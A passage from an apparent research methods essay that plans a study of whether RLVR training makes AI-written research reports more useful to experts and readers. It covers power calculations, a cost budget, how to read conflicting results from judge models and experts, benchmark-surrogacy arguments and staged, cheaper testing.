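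For accuracy, each comparison uses 3,900 checked claims from each arm. If 10% are unsupported and errors cluster slightly within reports, the margin of error for the difference between arms is about 1.8 percentage points. For the quiz, two readers per request in each of the two arms give 1,560 readings. If the difference between arms on a single request has a standard deviation of 31 points, the study has an 88% chance of detecting a 5-point gain.

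The quality claim requires meeting every condition, which is harder than meeting just one. If the true win rate is exactly 60% and accuracy and clarity haven't changed, the chance of meeting them all could be as low as 60%. At a true win rate of 65%, that chance is about 80% or more.

This budget is illustrative. It assumes a small model, experts at $100 an hour and readers at $30 an hour.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
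|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 runs at $6,000 and 3 short ones at $1,000 | $39,000 |
| Reports | 1,560 at $1 | $1,560 |
| Pilot | 40 pairs × 1.5 hours | $6,000 |
| Expert comparisons | 3 × 390 pairs × 1.5 hours | $175,500 |
| Second ratings, to measure agreement | 100 pairs × 1.5 hours | $15,000 |
| Judge panel | 3 models × 1,170 pairs × 2 orders at $0.50 | $3,510 |
| Quiz questions | 390 requests × 1.5 hours | $58,500 |
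| Quiz readers | 1,560 readings × 0.5 hours | $23,400 |
| Staff | Organisation and analysis | $75,000 |
| **Total** | | **$397,470** |

Experts' time makes up almost two-thirds of the total. With 40 experts, each would make about 29 comparisons, or 44 hours of work, so the whole study might take four months.

If the RLVR arm meets the conditions for the quality claim, the researchers can conclude that this method, applied to this starting model, makes reports in these fields more useful to experts without an important loss of accuracy or clarity. They can attribute the improvement to checkable rewards only if RLVR also beats the reward-model control.

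### When the measures disagree

**The judge panel's ratings show a gain and the experts' don't.** Suppose RLVR's win rate against the starting model is 64% with the judge panel and 51% with experts, with an interval from 45% to 57% for the experts' figure. That whole interval is below 60%, so the study has found no gain in usefulness large enough to matter. The calibration might show that the panel agrees with experts 80% of the time when they prefer the RLVR report, but only 53% of the time when they prefer the starting model's. That difference is enough to turn the experts' 51% into the panel's 64%. The researchers can conclude that RLVR produces reports this panel favors, and they should stop using the panel to compare such methods.

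The researchers should first check that the expert evaluation was a fair test. If the experts missed most of the planted errors in the pilot, or agreed with one another no more often than chance, then a finding of no difference is weak evidence about the reports. The judge may also have detected a real improvement that the overall verdicts missed. If the share of unsupported claims fell from 10% to 6%, the researchers can claim better accuracy, but the evidence for that claim is the source checks.

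**Experts prefer the reports, but accuracy falls.** Suppose RLVR wins 61% of comparisons while unsupported claims rise from 10% to 14%, with an interval for the rise from 2 to 6 points. The quality claim fails because the accuracy condition fails. Experts could prefer the less accurate reports even after checking the sources, because each expert checked only ten claims per report, and a 4-point rise adds an average of 0.4 unsupported claims to those ten. Few experts would notice that difference in a single pair, although it is clear across thousands of claims.

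The researchers may say that experts find the reports more useful and that the reports contain more errors. They shouldn't average the two results into one score after seeing them. They should also count errors per report, because longer reports contain more claims that could be wrong. A report with 40 claims at the old error rate of 10% has 4 errors on average, while one with 60 claims at the new rate of 14% has 8.4. Most of the new errors may be trivial, but unless the scoring rules already included severity, that is a hypothesis for the next study.

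**Experts find a gain, but readers don't benefit noticeably.** Suppose experts prefer the RLVR reports 62% of the time and all the other conditions for the quality claim hold, but quiz scores rise by only 1 point, with an interval from −2 to 4. The study supports the quality claim but counts against the claim that better reports leave readers noticeably better informed, because the interval excludes a 5-point gain. An interval from −4 to 8 would have left the claim about readers unresolved.

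The researchers can check how many of the quiz answers each set of reports contained. If the RLVR reports contained 75% of the answers and the starting model's reports 65%, readers missed most of the extra information, and the developer should work on presentation. Raman and colleagues would call this a failed outcome assumption. If both sets contained 75%, the experts were probably rewarding something the quiz doesn't cover, such as careful treatment of weak evidence.

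### From one method to many

If this study succeeded completely, it would provide only one pair of effects for the prediction claim, a benchmark gain and a quality gain for one method. Trial-level surrogacy requires such pairs for many comparable methods. Even the 18 trained models that Hu and colleagues compared provide none, because all the tasks had known answers.

Schultzberg simulated how many past changes a team needs before it can safely rely on a rule estimated from them. The rule was meant to limit the share of shipped changes that had no benefit or did harm to 5%. The true share exceeded 5% in 20% of simulations when the rule was estimated from 100 past changes, and in 6% when it was estimated from 400. A reduced version of the study above, with only the starting model, the RLVR arm and 390 expert comparisons, would cost about $76,500 per method in training and expert time, or about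 $7.65 million for 100 methods.

Smaller studies would make the record noisier. Suppose the true win rates of different methods vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 390 comparisons and three runs each, about 73% of the variation in measured win rates comes from true differences between methods. With 100 comparisons and one run, that share falls to 42%. Schultzberg's correction would still work, but the corrected estimate would be less certain.

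Researchers need to define the class of methods before they estimate anything. "RLVR on questions with short answers" might be one class and "training with a reward model" another. Schultzberg suggests two checks on such a grouping. A point of benchmark gain should correspond to about the same quality gain in each subgroup, and a rule fitted to some methods should correctly predict the average quality gain of others.

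If developers then start accepting methods on benchmark gains alone, they need randomised audits to check whether the accepted methods achieve the average quality gain that their acceptance rule predicts. In Schultzberg's running example, changes shipped without an A/B test should raise the outcome by 0.38 points on average, so a much lower average in the audits would be a warning. He also notes that a team can weaken its rule by revising a change until it just clears the threshold. Developers who adjust a training method until its benchmark score is high enough would weaken their rule in the same way.

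### When a full study is too slow or too expensive

A four-month study can take longer than the gap between releases. GPT-5.3 Instant appeared about three months after GPT-5.2, so a study of the earlier model would have ended too late. That is a good reason not to run a full study for every product. A developer can instead test a training method thoroughly once and then run a small check on each new model, though the results for later models would be less certain.

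Many small research groups can't afford $400,000 or collect 1,560 readings. Raman and colleagues answer a similar objection about healthcare by proposing to test in stages. They suggest first comparing the benchmark's assumptions with real use, then collecting a few real conversations to check the task assumptions, and running trials only for the outcome assumptions that matter most and lack evidence. They argue that this limits the cost and concentrates it at the start. Their argument is persuasive for the early stages, but a trial costs the same however well those stages went.

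For research reports, the stages might look like this. The costs use the prices above and leave out training and staff.

| Stage | Cost | Claim it can support | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, with repeated runs | Very low | The benchmark claim | Any conclusion about reports |
| 50 expert comparisons | $7,500 | A very large gain or loss in usefulness | Win rates between about 30% and 70%, which it will often miss |
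| Source checks for 150 requests in one field | $15,000 | A change in the share of unsupported claims in that field | Usefulness, clarity, other fields, and changes under about 4 points |
| Expert comparisons with the starting model and the format control | $117,000 | The quality claim | Whether another reward would have done better, and whether readers benefit |
| The readers' quiz | $82,000 | Better-informed readers | What they later do with the information |

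A developer can stop at any stage, as long as they claim only what the completed stages support. "RLVR reduced unsupported claims in public health reports" is much narrower than "RLVR improves research reports", but a group with $15,000 can test it properly. A developer could also run a smaller quiz, but with 100 requests instead of 390, the smallest gain it could reliably detect would be about 9 points rather than 5.

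Staged testing makes it tempting to try many variants and report the best. If a developer tests ten variants that make no difference, there is a 22% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰) that at least one will have an interval entirely above 50%. The developer should therefore test the winner again on new requests. If the results are also meant to support the prediction claim, the developer should send a random selection of the methods that failed on the benchmarks to the expert stage too.

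Five groups could also share the work. If each paid for 78 requests from the same random sample and used the same instructions and arms, together they would have the full 390. Each group would have to give up some control over the questions, and they could use the requests and the quiz only once, because developers may train on them after publication.
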